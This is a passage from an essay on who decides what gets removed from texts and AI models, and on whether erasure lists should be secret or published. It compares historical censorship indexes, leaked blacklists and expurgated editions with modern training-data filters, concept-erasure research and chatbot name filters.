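Companies that run commercial models have powers much like Harriet Bowdler's. Within the limits of the law, they name the categories in a usage policy that customers must accept. They also choose the entries and carry out the removal. They can change their minds quickly. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora on 30 September 2025, copyright owners had to opt out if they did not want their characters in it. Within days, as videos of well-known characters spread, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners finer control, closer to an opt-in.

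Developers usually train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort content, and remove whatever it scores above some threshold. They seldom write out individual entries, as the compilers of an expurgatory index did. Glarou and Jaggi used a classifier to drop a fifth of their training text, far more than anyone could read. What is removed therefore depends on whoever labelled the examples and whoever set the threshold, and neither may have thought about any particular page that was removed.

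Researchers who develop erasure methods also need concepts to test them on. Xiahou and colleagues sort the targets in earlier work into unwanted subjects such as nudity, violence and gore, styles such as Van Gogh's, and objects such as churches and parachutes. They tested their own method on four concepts from an existing benchmark. Although nobody has campaigned to remove parachutes from image generators, parachutes and churches became popular targets because both belong to Imagenette, a set of ten kinds of object that researchers use for quick experiments. These objects are easily recognised, so a program can check whether an erasure worked. Researchers in several papers similarly chose celebrities whose faces a free recognition program identifies reliably.

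Van Gogh is also a convenient substitute, because his style is easy to recognise and any heirs are unlikely to object to the experiment. Xiahou and colleagues use his style as an example of a copyrighted style that a model might imitate, but he died in 1890 and his paintings have long been out of copyright.

The categories in this research often come from companies. The test prompts that Gandikota and colleagues used cover hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, the same seven headings as in OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E 2. A company's choice of categories for its own customers became part of a standard academic test. Like the censors with the Frankfurt catalogue, researchers have good practical reasons to reuse an existing list, and shared tests let them compare methods. But a method can do well on parachutes and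 Van Gogh without anyone learning how it would handle harassment, which has no typical appearance.

A developer who publishes a model's weights no longer controls whether removed content stays removed. Xiahou and colleagues assume that the developer is not responsible for what users do to the model after release. This simplifies their experiment, but a legislature might well disagree.

### Child-protection bodies and the LAION-5B dataset

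Almost everybody agrees that images of child sexual abuse should be removed, and specialists choose which ones to list. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the web, and developers trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection contained more than three thousand links to suspected abuse images, and LAION took it offline.

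LAION could not compile its own list of child sexual abuse images because collecting or even looking through them is a crime in most countries. Bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection do this work with official permission. Their analysts examine a reported image and, if it is illegal, record its hash, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone with a list of hashes can check a collection for matches without seeing the images. LAION compared its links with lists from these two bodies and from Stanford, removed 2,236 links, and published the cleaned collection as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024.

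In this case legislatures named the category, analysts chose the entries, and LAION carried out the removal. The arrangement suits material that is illegal almost everywhere and few people may lawfully inspect. But LAION had to take the lists on trust, and a hash list covers only pictures that somebody has already found and examined.

### Families, estates and individuals

Relatives sometimes help decide what happens to a dead person's work. The Inquisition in Modena had declared the literary critic Lodovico Castelvetro a heretic, and he spent the rest of his life in exile. In 1599 the local inquisitor told Rome that Castelvetro's relatives wanted him to review some of the dead man's manuscript poems for possible printing. The next inquisitor assembled the bishop and ten theologians and canon lawyers to examine and expurgate the papers. The family took part to get more of Castelvetro's work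 into circulation, but the churchmen decided what to cut.

OpenAI's video generator, Sora, originally required the consent of living people before it would show them, but allowed videos of historical figures. Some users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate found disrespectful, and his daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop. On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and the estate announced that, at the estate's request, Sora would no longer produce videos of him while the company improved its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged strong free speech reasons for allowing portrayals of historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. It invited representatives of other figures to make similar requests. The estate therefore chose to have King removed, though OpenAI decided what kinds of people could be removed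 and carried out the removal.

European law gives living people a power of this kind over information about themselves. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, a person can ask an organisation to erase data about them. The request must rest on one of several grounds, such as that the organisation no longer needs the data or obtained them unlawfully. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if it needs the data for purposes that the law protects, including freedom of expression, legal duties and some kinds of research.

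The right to erasure is easier to apply to a database than to a model. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI had said that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a regulator could order a developer to erase unlawfully used training data or, in some cases, the model itself. Developers would like concept erasure to work because the alternatives are hiding every answer about someone or destroying the whole model.

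### China's national standard

China has set out its requirements in unusual detail. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It divides the risks into five categories:

- content that violates "core socialist values"
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as breaches of intellectual property or trade secrets
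- infringement of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation
- inaccurate or unreliable content in services where this is especially dangerous, such as medical advice

Under these come 31 particular risks, which range from inciting the overthrow of the state to discriminating by age or occupation.

The standard grew out of a technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024. That document requires a company to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks under "core socialist values" and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. It also requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

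For a further test, of refusals, the company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set covers China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political. Unified Concept Editing likewise requires the editor to list concepts to preserve as well as concepts to erase.

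The government names the categories, but each company compiles its own 10,000 keywords. "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but officials have used these requirements to decide whether a company may offer a service to the public. A company could lose its permission for leaving out a sensitive word, whereas including a harmless one will probably just annoy some users. Companies therefore have good reason to list more words than the government asked for, and the 5 per cent limit on wrongful refusals only partly counteracts this.

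### Comparing the cases

Most of these arrangements divide the three powers between several parties. The exceptions are the Bowdlers and the companies that run commercial models.

| Case | Naming the categories | Choosing the entries | Carrying out the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman expurgatory index, 1607 | Council of Trent and popes | Physicians and theologians proposed, Guanzelli decided | Censors and owners |
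| Philip II's edict, 1570 | The Crown, by its own claim | Council of Trent's list, plus a supplement | Officials under the Duke of Alva |
| *The Family Shakespeare* | The Bowdlers | The Bowdlers | The Bowdlers |
| Commercial models | Developer, within the law | Developer, often through a classifier | Developer |
| Research on erasure | Earlier papers and company policies | Researchers, often from existing tests | Researchers |
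| Re-LAION-5B | Legislatures | Child-protection bodies and Stanford | LAION |
| King's likeness in Sora | OpenAI | King's estate | OpenAI |
| GDPR request | EU legislators | The person concerned | The organisation with the data |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Chinese government | Service providers | Service providers |

### Who should choose

Pasquale's complaint of 1559 is still a good argument for leaving the choice to experts. People who do not understand a subject will remove important material and overlook dangerous material. A biologist is more likely than a lawyer to know which paragraph about a virus would help someone make a weapon. But experts also have their own interests. The theologians of Paris and Louvain condemned their colleagues, and Cremonini had his own safety to think about. Expertise is also much more useful for choosing entries than for naming categories. A toxicologist can judge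 how much a passage would help a poisoner, but knowing toxicology is not enough to decide whether pharmacy students should still be able to read it.

Naming categories looks more like a job for voters and their representatives, because everyone has to live with the result. The United States Congress did this in the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The person pictured chooses which images go on the list by reporting them, and the platform has 48 hours to remove them. Developers can also consult the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained a model to follow them.

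Majorities can still be unfair to minorities, both in what they remove and in what they keep. The American school reader of 1839 with a chapter on Luther's character probably bothered few Protestant parents, and it became a public issue only when a Catholic bishop objected. A model also has users in many countries, most of whom had no vote. The division of labour behind the hash lists, in which legislatures name the category and specialists choose the entries, is probably the best arrangement described here. It works partly because the category is clear and hardly anyone defends the material. The same was not true of heresy in a divided Europe, nor is it true of political misinformation today.

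Letting the market choose avoids the need for agreement on what to remove. Families who wanted a decent Shakespeare could buy one, other readers were unaffected, and competitors offered dozens of versions with different cuts. A buyer could also compare the Bowdlers' text with a complete one to see what was missing. Users of a model can rarely make that comparison, and only a few companies make the most capable models. More seriously, the people harmed by a model's output are often not its customers. A woman whose neighbour makes a fake nude picture of her gains nothing by choosing a different model herself.

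An individual right to removal is clearly better for the person harmed. She knows about the harm, and she doesn't have to persuade a committee or wait for an election. But when one person removes something, everyone else loses it too. That loss hardly matters for a private person's address but matters a great deal for a politician's record, which is why the GDPR makes an exception for freedom of expression. When heirs control the material, their financial interests may also differ from the dead person's wishes. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate had licensed his speeches to another studio before Ava DuVernay made *Selma*, her 2014 film about his voting-rights campaign, so she had to write new ones that sounded like him.

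## Secret lists and published lists

Whoever draws up an erasure list must also decide who may see it. Readers can use a published list to find the material its compilers wanted to remove. If the list is secret, outsiders cannot catch its mistakes or tell whether officials are removing things for reasons they would not admit in public.

The Catholic Church had to publish its lists, because owners and booksellers could not give up or correct a book unless they knew the Church objected to it. According to Marcus, the early indexes were read aloud from pulpits, nailed to cathedral doors and distributed to booksellers. An expurgatory index revealed more than a list of banned titles did, because it showed where each condemned passage was.

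### Protestant readers of Catholic lists

Lardner's *… through these words comes opinions into the world* describes a pirated edition of the 1571 Antwerp expurgatory index, which Jean Mareschal, a printer living in exile in Heidelberg, produced for Protestant readers in 1586. He left the place of printing off the title page to suggest Lyon, and he dedicated the book to Johann Casimir, a Protestant prince. Protestants who owned an uncensored copy of a listed book could use the index to find the passages that Catholic theologians most wanted removed, and those who owned a censored copy could see where the text was incomplete.

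Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, compiled his own list from the Catholic ones. His *Index generalis librorum prohibitorum à pontificiis* (1627) lists alphabetically the books that Catholic authorities had banned, along with editions they had expurgated or meant to expurgate. On the title page, James says that the catalogue is for the Bodleian's use and specially designed for its curators.

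James cared about editions because he believed that Catholic editors had tampered with the writings of the early Church. *Athenæ Oxonienses*, a seventeenth-century dictionary of Oxford writers, lists a work of 1625 in which he asked the English clergy to restore "authors corrupted by Papists". A year later he published samples of the alleged corruptions in Cyprian, Ambrose and others. Librarians who shared his worry would want editions printed before censors had altered the texts.

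It is less certain how far the Bodleian bought books this way. Thomas Fisher Rare Book Library's *Books of Religion and Science*, the text of an exhibition in Toronto, says James, the Bodleian's first librarian, regularly searched the Roman Index for books and editions to buy. This fits the title page of 1627, but the exhibition text cites no document and names no purchase. James had also given up his post in 1620, so only his successors could have bought from the printed catalogue as librarians.

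Private collectors may have been drawn to banned books too. William King, a Protestant archbishop in Ireland, owned a 1605 book by Jean Bodin, whose complete works were on the Index by 1628. Lardner asks how many listed books survive because collectors like King took an interest in them, but King may have wanted to read Bodin for reasons unrelated to the ban.

Some editors unintentionally produced a guide to indecent passages. The Roman poet Martial wrote many short poems, and the 1680 edition in the French *ad usum Delphini* series moved the obscene ones to the back of the book. In the first canto of *Don Juan* (1819), Lord Byron gave his young hero an edition like this and joked that the appendix "saves, in fact, the trouble of an index". He added a note insisting that such a book existed. The editors had kept the text complete for scholars, but a schoolboy could now find the obscene poems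 by turning to the last pages instead of searching the whole book.

### Censorship as a way of spreading books

Marcus claims more broadly that the Catholic censorship of medical books was itself "a form of promulgation, albeit limited". The Church discussed with physicians what was useful in a banned book such as Fuchs's, then licensed people to read corrected copies, and so ended up approving a supervised readership for a Protestant's work.

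By 1670 the physician Francesco Redi, who had a licence for many prohibited books, could joke to his patron Leopoldo de' Medici that he would have done worse than Adam if God had forbidden books instead of fruit.

This limited promulgation worked mainly for the educated. Marcus accepts that the Church kept some texts out of circulation, and cites the historian Gigliola Fragnito's finding that bans on religious books in Italian separated readers who knew Latin from those who did not. Physicians had also owned Fuchs and Gessner before 1559, so the discussions after the ban restored access more than they created it. Marcus explains how listed books stayed in use, but she does not establish that the Index won them more readers than they would otherwise have had.

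Machielsen thinks a ban could promote a book among some readers, and compares the Index to the Swedish advertisements for Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, which used Norway's ban on the film as a selling point. Nobody can count the readers a ban gained for a book in 1600, but researchers have tried to measure the effect in American libraries.

### Library loans after book bans

For *Book Bans in American Libraries*, Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025) obtained monthly loan figures for 38 states from a library supplier. The figures covered January 2021 to June 2022, when school districts and some public libraries were removing many books about race, gender and sexuality. The researchers found 468 such books and focused on the 25 that libraries had removed most often. They compared these with 349 books on other subjects that people had been borrowing about as often.

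They estimated the effect of a ban with this equation:

log yᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + γⱼ + τₜ + β Dᵢₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

y is the number of loans of book i in state j in month t. The terms α, γ and τ account for differences in loans between books, states and months, and ε is the part left unexplained. D is 1 for a banned book from the month after its first ban anywhere in the country, and 0 otherwise. β measures how much faster loans of the banned books grew than loans of the comparison books. Its estimate is 0.113, and since e^0.113 is about 1.12, the bans raised loans by about 12 per cent over the next six months.

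Loans of the 25 books also rose by about 11 per cent in states that had no bans. In Seattle, where the researchers could see borrowers' ages, children borrowed more of these books after bans in other states. Only authors who had written few earlier books gained, with loans of their books rising by about a quarter. Books that got a lot of attention on Twitter did much better than the others. This suggests that the bans worked as advertising, which helps an unknown author more than a famous one.

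For the other 443 banned books, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found no measurable effect. Libraries had mostly removed these in large batches, and few newspapers or Twitter users mentioned them individually. So being on a list had little effect on a book unless people talked about it, and a compiler who publishes hundreds of entries at once probably draws attention to very few of them.

School districts do not usually announce their bans. The researchers took their lists from PEN America, a writers' organisation, and the American Library Association. Both groups oppose the bans and, like Mareschal and James, publicised the censors' choices for their own purposes.

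The study's loan figures are state totals, so the researchers could not see what happened to readers at the libraries that removed the books. Every ban was local, and a reader could usually borrow the book somewhere else or buy it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a national ban might have a different effect.

Bans can also reduce what libraries buy. Education Week (2023) reported research by Kirsten Slungaard Mumma on 65 books with LGBTQ characters that were published in the summer of 2022. Schools in districts where a book had been challenged in the previous school year were 55 per cent less likely to have acquired one of them. She said this could matter much more than removing any one title. The two findings are compatible, since a publicised ban can attract readers to one book while librarians quietly avoid buying the next.

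### The Polish censors' instructions

In communist Poland even the censorship rules were secret. Tomasz Strzyżewski, a censor in the Kraków branch of the state censorship office, systematically copied its instructions and reports. According to Kirkus Reviews (1984), he took a ferry to Sweden in 1977, supposedly for a holiday, with the papers strapped to his legs in plastic bags. Aneks, a Polish émigré publisher in London, printed them as *The Black Book of Polish Censorship*.

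An August 1978 essay in The New York Review of Books quotes many of the instructions. Censors had to cut national totals for road accidents, fires and drownings. They also had to keep annual coffee consumption out of print so that nobody could work out how much coffee Poland was re-exporting. Newspapers could report that Czechoslovak factories were polluting the rivers the two countries shared, but not that Polish factories were doing the same.

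Some of the prohibitions covered facts that were already public. Everybody in Poland knew that the country sold meat to the Soviet Union, yet the ban on mentioning these sales was "strictly for the information of censor groups". Another instruction forbade publishing exchange rates that any traveller could read at a bank window. The government was hiding the censorship itself, because the constitution promised a free press.

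Secrecy worked partly because these cuts left no mark. The owner of an inked-over volume could see that a line was missing, but a Pole who read about Czechoslovak pollution had no reason to suspect that anything had been cut. According to the Institute of National Remembrance, a Polish state body, the book shocked even people who dealt with censors every day (IPN, 2010). Writers knew what censors had cut from their own work but could not see the whole pattern.

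Publishing the lists helped outsiders understand the system but did not end it. Keston College's *Polish Censorship Instructions* made the section on religion available in English. *Censorship in the Polish People's Republic towards writers in exile* (Gardocki, 2015) covers instructions from the early 1980s, so censors were still using such lists after the leak. A 1981 law made some cuts visible by allowing newspapers to mark a deletion with dashes in brackets and cite the article of the law behind it, and some did so for years.

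### Australia's leaked blacklist

The Australian Communications and Media Authority kept a list of banned web pages, which it supplied to companies that made optional filtering software. In 2009 the communications minister, Stephen Conroy, was proposing to make every internet provider block the listed pages. The authority said the list consisted largely of child pornography and sexual violence, but refused to publish it.

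In March 2009 WikiLeaks published what it said was Australia's web blacklist. *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern* (Gelineau, 2009) reported that many of the list's roughly 2,400 addresses were clearly for child pornography, and that others belonged to poker sites, a kennel, a dental practice and a consultant on school canteens. Computerworld's *Australia's Web blacklist leaked* reported that it also included two bus companies, a tour operator and several Wikipedia entries.

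The government denied that the leaked list was its own, which it said had contained only about 1,000 addresses on the same date. In *Answering a few questions about the leaked blacklist*, Electronic Frontiers Australia accepted that the two lists were probably not identical. But the dates when entries were added to the leaked list closely matched the authority's published monthly figures, so the group thought it was probably the official list with older entries or a software company's additions mixed in. The monthly figures were useful evidence even though they did not identify any page.

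Kelly Wilson, a manager at the dental practice, first heard about the listing from a reporter. She said the authority had confirmed it but not explained it. Someone had hacked the practice's site more than a year earlier and briefly sent its visitors to a pornographic one, so the entry may once have been correct. The canteen consultant, Jocelyn Ashcroft, was told her site was not on the official list, but because the list was secret, she did not know whether to believe this.

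Nobody outside the authority could tell how often it removed old entries. Australian mailing list contributor rene (2009) noted in *ACMA Internet Filter List Leaked* that officials had told the Senate they updated the list weekly, but had not made clear whether that included deletions. Electronic Frontiers Australia said that site owners also had no right of appeal.

The leak was also harmful, because it let anyone use the list to look for child pornography. Checking the list was dangerous too. Electronic Frontiers Australia warned that anyone who passed it on might face up to ten years in prison, since a court could treat sharing the links as distributing abuse material. The group also argued that a leak was inevitable once every internet provider in the country held a copy. The government dropped its plan for such a broad compulsory filter in 2012.

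### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found more names that did the same. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists six: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza. A reporter's tests in 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* confirmed the problem for Turley and Zittrain, both law professors.

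A report in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a fixed output filter. Willison (2024) notes that the names caused no trouble for developers using OpenAI's API, so the company had blocked the names in its consumer apps but left them in the model. Several of the people named had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, including Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023.

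OpenAI explained the block on only one of the names, David Mayer. According to ZME Science, it told the Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", and it fixed the error within a day. It did not say what the tool was for. Users had meanwhile suggested that a member of the Rothschild family had arranged the block, which he denied, or that it targeted a Chechen militant who had used the name as an alias.

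The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names still produced errors after this fix, and it is unclear when or whether OpenAI unblocked them all. OpenAI has since been more open in at least one case, when it announced that it had removed Martin Luther King Jr. from Sora at his estate's request.

A filter that matches a name affects everyone with that name. One user who changed their name to David Mayer in ChatGPT's settings found that the chatbot would not acknowledge it, according to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*. A teacher with a pupil called David Faber would have had trouble using the app to write a class list.

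Users discovered this secret list because the error was abrupt. If OpenAI had trained the model to change the subject politely, or had left these people out of its training data, far fewer users would have noticed. When a removal is harder to detect, the public depends more on the developer to disclose it.

### Which parts of a list can be public

The keeper of a secret list can withhold the entries and still publish what the categories are, who authorised them, how many entries each contains and how many of those are wrong. This information is safe to publish because it doesn't help anyone find an abuse image.

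If Australia had published a count for each category, the public would have learned without a leak that the list included gambling sites and legal pornography. The counts would not have exposed the mistaken listing of the dentist's site, because officials would presumably have counted it as pornography. To find such mistakes, someone independent has to check a random sample. ZDNet Australia's *Wikileaks spills ACMA blacklist* counted 2,395 pages on the leaked list. Suppose an authorised inspector checked 300 of them at random and found 6 that did not belong there. That rate of 2 per cent would suggest about 48 wrong entries in all, and very probably between 20 and 100. The authority could publish this estimate without identifying any page, though the dentist would still need a way to ask about her own site.

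The Polish government could not have published even the categories it censored. Announcing that newspapers must not mention meat sales to the Soviet Union would have drawn attention to the sales and to the censorship. Governments can usually name a category of legitimate secrets, such as troop movements, without revealing the secrets. When a category is too embarrassing to publish, officials are probably protecting themselves.

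Published categories can still be too vague to restrain anyone. China's standard for generative AI services lists categories of risk, but readers cannot tell from it which criticisms of the government a company will block. Examples of permitted and forbidden answers would make the categories easier to judge.

Names are harder to publish, because a person who asks to be left alone does not want to appear on a public list of people who asked. OpenAI could still have said that it blocked a small number of names after complaints about false statements, and it could have shown users that explanation instead of an unexplained error. By its own account, at least one of the six known names was blocked by mistake. A useful error rate would also have to include people who merely shared a listed name.

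For material that is only rude, offensive or heretical, the keeper can normally publish the entries too, so that outsiders can check every one. At worst, the appendix to Martial led some schoolboys to read obscene Latin, and the American loan figures suggest that most entries on a long list attract little interest.

That reassurance does not extend to dangerous technical knowledge, where a single determined reader can do great harm. If developers published a list of the documents they had left out of a model's training data because the documents could help someone make a weapon, that reader could use it as a reading list. Publishing the classifier that chose the documents could be almost as bad, since anyone could run it on a public collection of web pages and recover much of the list. Developers can still publish the category, the share of text they removed and how often specialists disagreed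 with the classifier. They can also demonstrate the same method on a harmless subject, as Glarou and Jaggi did with medicine, and let outsiders examine every page it removes.

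## How removals spread to later copies

A removal spreads when a cut made for one place, audience or purpose reaches people who never asked for it. This happens when publishers and developers copy an already altered text, reuse an erasure list written for another purpose, or send changes to people who already have a copy.

### The Basel Talmud

Daniel Bomberg of Venice printed the first complete Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and debate, between about 1520 and 1523. In 1553 the pope ordered it burned, and copies became so scarce that leading rabbis in Padua and Mantua had none to consult when they gave rulings. A later pope, Pius IV, allowed it again in 1564, provided that censors corrected it and printers kept the word "Talmud" off the title page.

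*Die frühneuzeitlichen Talmudausgaben im Bestand des Jüdischen Museums der Schweiz* (Langenegger, 2023) describes the edition that resulted. In 1578 Simon Günzburg, a Torah scribe from Frankfurt, contracted with the Basel printer Ambrosius Froben for 1,100 copies, which they hoped to sell in Catholic countries as well. Marco Marino, a censor working in Italy, cut and altered an earlier Venetian edition and sent the pages to Basel. Where the Talmud gives the wicked twelve months in hell, he added that the truly wicked stay there for ever. Froben had to leave out the whole tractate on idolatry, and a press in Kraków printed it separately in 1580 so that owners could bind it in.

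Some of the changes ruined the sense. In an example from Heller (2016), *Who can discern his errors?*, a Roman pushes a rabbi out of a privy. The rabbi applies a Bible verse to the Roman by reading the word *adam* ("man") as *edom*, a rabbinic name for Rome. The censor removed the pun by changing *edom* to "a Persian".

The edition failed in the market Marino had censored it for. Rome disliked his work and banned the Talmud outright again in 1596. Jewish buyers disliked the edition too, but according to Langenegger it still became the basis of later editions for centuries. Library and Archives Canada agrees that most later editions depended on it. Printers had practical reasons to use it, since older copies were scarce and the Basel editors had corrected several hundred wrong biblical references. According to Virtual Judaica's auction listing, *Babylonian Talmud, Tractate Sukkah, Basle 1580*,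 publishers were unwilling to admit they had worked from it, so many buyers probably did not know which text they had.

Printers in Lublin followed the Basel edition so closely between 1617 and 1639 that they copied even its decorated initials. The initials show that they worked from that edition, but don't prove that they kept every removal, and Virtual Judaica names Poland as one source of uncensored editions.

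Individual passages give firmer evidence. Heller follows a page about money disputes between Jews and non-Jews, which Bomberg had printed in full. An edition printed in Frankfurt an der Oder in 1697–99 has a large blank space that shows readers something is missing. Printers in the same town closed the gap in their 1734–39 edition of the Talmud, so the page looked complete. Modern editions have the text again.

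Another passage concerns Ben Satda, a man hanged on the eve of Passover, whom Christian censors took to be Jesus. Immanuel Benveniste printed the passage in Amsterdam in the 1640s, and so did a printer in Sulzbach in about 1696. The two full sets of the Talmud that printers in Sulzbach issued after 1755 omit it, as do most modern editions. Later printers copied a cut text even though an uncut one was in circulation, in Sulzbach's case one printed in the same town.

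Some of the cuts predate the Basel edition. Gershom Soncino, a Jewish printer who issued parts of the Talmud before Bomberg, left out words such as "Jesus" and "the Nazarene" as a precaution. Langenegger notes that Bomberg copied Soncino's omissions and made some of his own. Bomberg dropped the whole passage on the trial of Jesus, from which Soncino had removed only the name.

Copied changes can also mislead scholars who explain the text. In one tractate, God mourns, "Woe is me, for I destroyed my Temple". A Christian censor changed this to "Woe to the children" and blamed the destruction on their sins. The altered wording passed into the Vilna edition of the 1880s, the model for most Talmuds since. According to *Tractate Avodah Zarah*, from the Talmud blog Talmudology, the editors of the English Schottenstein edition translated the censor's words and added a note drawing a religious lesson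 from them. The more recent Koren edition restores the original.

Jewish publishers also printed the missing passages separately. In the 102-page booklet *Ḳevutsat ha-hashmaṭot* ("Collection of omissions"), the compiler promised to supply everything that had dropped out of the Talmud and its main commentaries since Benveniste's edition. Later versions were titled *Ḥesronot ha-Shas* ("What is missing from the Talmud"). In one from about 1860, the anonymous compiler says he copied the passages "word for word and letter for letter" from an old, complete Talmud, according to Kestenbaum's *Chesronoth HaShas* (2022). The printer gave neither date nor place, which Winners Auctions attributes to "obvious reasons", presumably fear of the censor. These booklets helped only readers who knew that their Talmud was incomplete, and after printers closed the gaps, readers could no longer see on the page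 that anything was missing.

### The school edition of *Fahrenheit 451*

Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451* (1953) is about firemen who burn books. In 1967 his American publisher, Ballantine, produced an edition for high schools. Barrett (2011), in a bibliography of the novel's printings titled *Fahrenheit 451*, reports that the editors deleted or replaced about 100 words and phrases in a text of some 50,000 words. They took out "Good God" and "damn shame", and changed a passage about people keeping their navels clean to refer to their ears instead. The editors were inconsistent, cutting "to hell with it" from a sentence but leaving "your sex and heroin". Ballantine had told Bradbury about the series for schools, but not about the changes.

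For several years Ballantine printed the full text for general readers and the school text for pupils. It then accidentally used the school text for the ordinary paperback. This may have happened because the two versions looked almost the same, since the editors had changed scattered words without resetting the rest of the type. According to Barrett, only expurgated copies were printed in the United States from April 1976 to November 1977. Nobody noticed until students and teachers at two high schools asked Bradbury why their copies differed from older ones. Ballantine reset the book in 1979, and Bradbury wrote an afterword about the episode.

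Reason's *Fahrenheit 451 Was Once Sanitized for Public Schools* (2022) gives the more common account, in which Ballantine sold only the school version from 1973 until Bradbury complained in 1979. Barrett's dates for the start are more reliable, because she traced the individual printings and lists ordinary ones with the full text as late as December 1975. The end date is less clear, because she also lists two undated expurgated printings after the November 1977 one, so shops may have kept selling the cut text until the new edition appeared.

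### A word list for search suggestions

People who reuse an erasure list can spread its removals to texts its compiler never saw. The stock-photo company Shutterstock wrote the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words" to keep crude terms out of its search-box suggestions. Wrongly listing a word did little harm there, since users could still type it.

Google researchers later used this list to build C4, a collection of English web pages for training language models. They started with a copy of the web from April 2019 and discarded every page that contained any listed word. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection with and without this step. They found that it reduced the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. The list removed about 8 per cent of the documents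 but 21 per cent of the text.

The two percentages differ because long documents have more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose one word in 10,000 is on the list and listed words occur at random. A document of n words is then kept with probability (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which is 97 per cent for a 300-word page and 37 per cent for a 10,000-word report. Real words cluster by subject, so this model is rough, but the documents discarded from C4 were indeed longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with about 430 for those that remained.

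Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 discarded documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identities they checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to get a page discarded. They read a small sample of discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages. Some were about same-sex marriage.

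A program trained on tweets then estimated each document's dialect. The list had removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. The program can misjudge a document's dialect, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain such large differences.

Developers trained well-known models on C4, including Google's T5 and Switch Transformer, and others built on those models. UnifiedQA, for example, is a question-answering model made by fine-tuning T5. Dodge and colleagues measured what the list removed from the data and predicted that models trained on C4 would do worse with text by and about minorities. They did not test this prediction by training one model on data filtered with the list and another on data filtered without it.

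They advised against filtering by word lists. Many later developers have preferred other methods, but some of these also depend on borrowed lists. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR 22.01, a collection for training general-purpose models. Its makers identified adult pages with UT1, a set of lists of web addresses usually used to control internet access in schools, so a choice made for pupils affected the collection. UT1's adult list had about 3.7 million records, including whole sites, such as some social networks, where users post material that may be adult.

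Newer projects rely more on classifiers. To make FineWeb-Edu in 2024, the AI company Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 model score several hundred thousand pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on the scores and kept the pages the classifier rated highly. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used keywords only to flag suspicious documents, and a classifier then judged most of them. A classifier can consider a whole page, so it need not reject a page over one crude word. But developers can reuse a classifier as easily as a word list, and it is harder to tell what kinds of pages it favors.

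### Changes sent to existing copies

Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, fell from power in 1953, shortly after the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* published an admiring article about him. The publisher wrote to subscribers to recommend cutting out four pages and his portrait "with scissors or a razor blade". Time quoted the letter, which specified pages 21 to 24 of Volume V. Brumberg, who edited an American government journal on communism, dates the letter to early 1954 but gives the volume as II, probably by mistake.

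The publisher enclosed replacement pages. iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial* explains that owners had to leave a margin of the old paper and paste the new pages to it. To fill the space, the editors had expanded the article on the Bering Sea to about ten times its length, with four photographs. The Los Angeles Times' *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991) describes the letter as an order, and a Soviet citizen in 1954 may well have read it as one. But the publisher depended on each owner to cut out the old pages, and the surviving accounts do not establish how many did.

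E-book sellers can change copies they have already sold without the owner's help. In 2023 Puffin issued revised editions of Roald Dahl's children's books, with hundreds of changes to descriptions of weight, sex, race and mental health. Augustus Gloop in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* went from "enormously fat" to "enormous". After protests, Puffin promised to keep the old texts in print. But some people who had bought the e-books before the revision found that an automatic update had replaced the wording in their copies, while old paperbacks kept the original text.

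The Soviet subscribers received a letter telling them exactly what the publisher wanted to remove, but an automatic update may arrive without notice. A reader who no longer has the old file cannot compare it with the new one.

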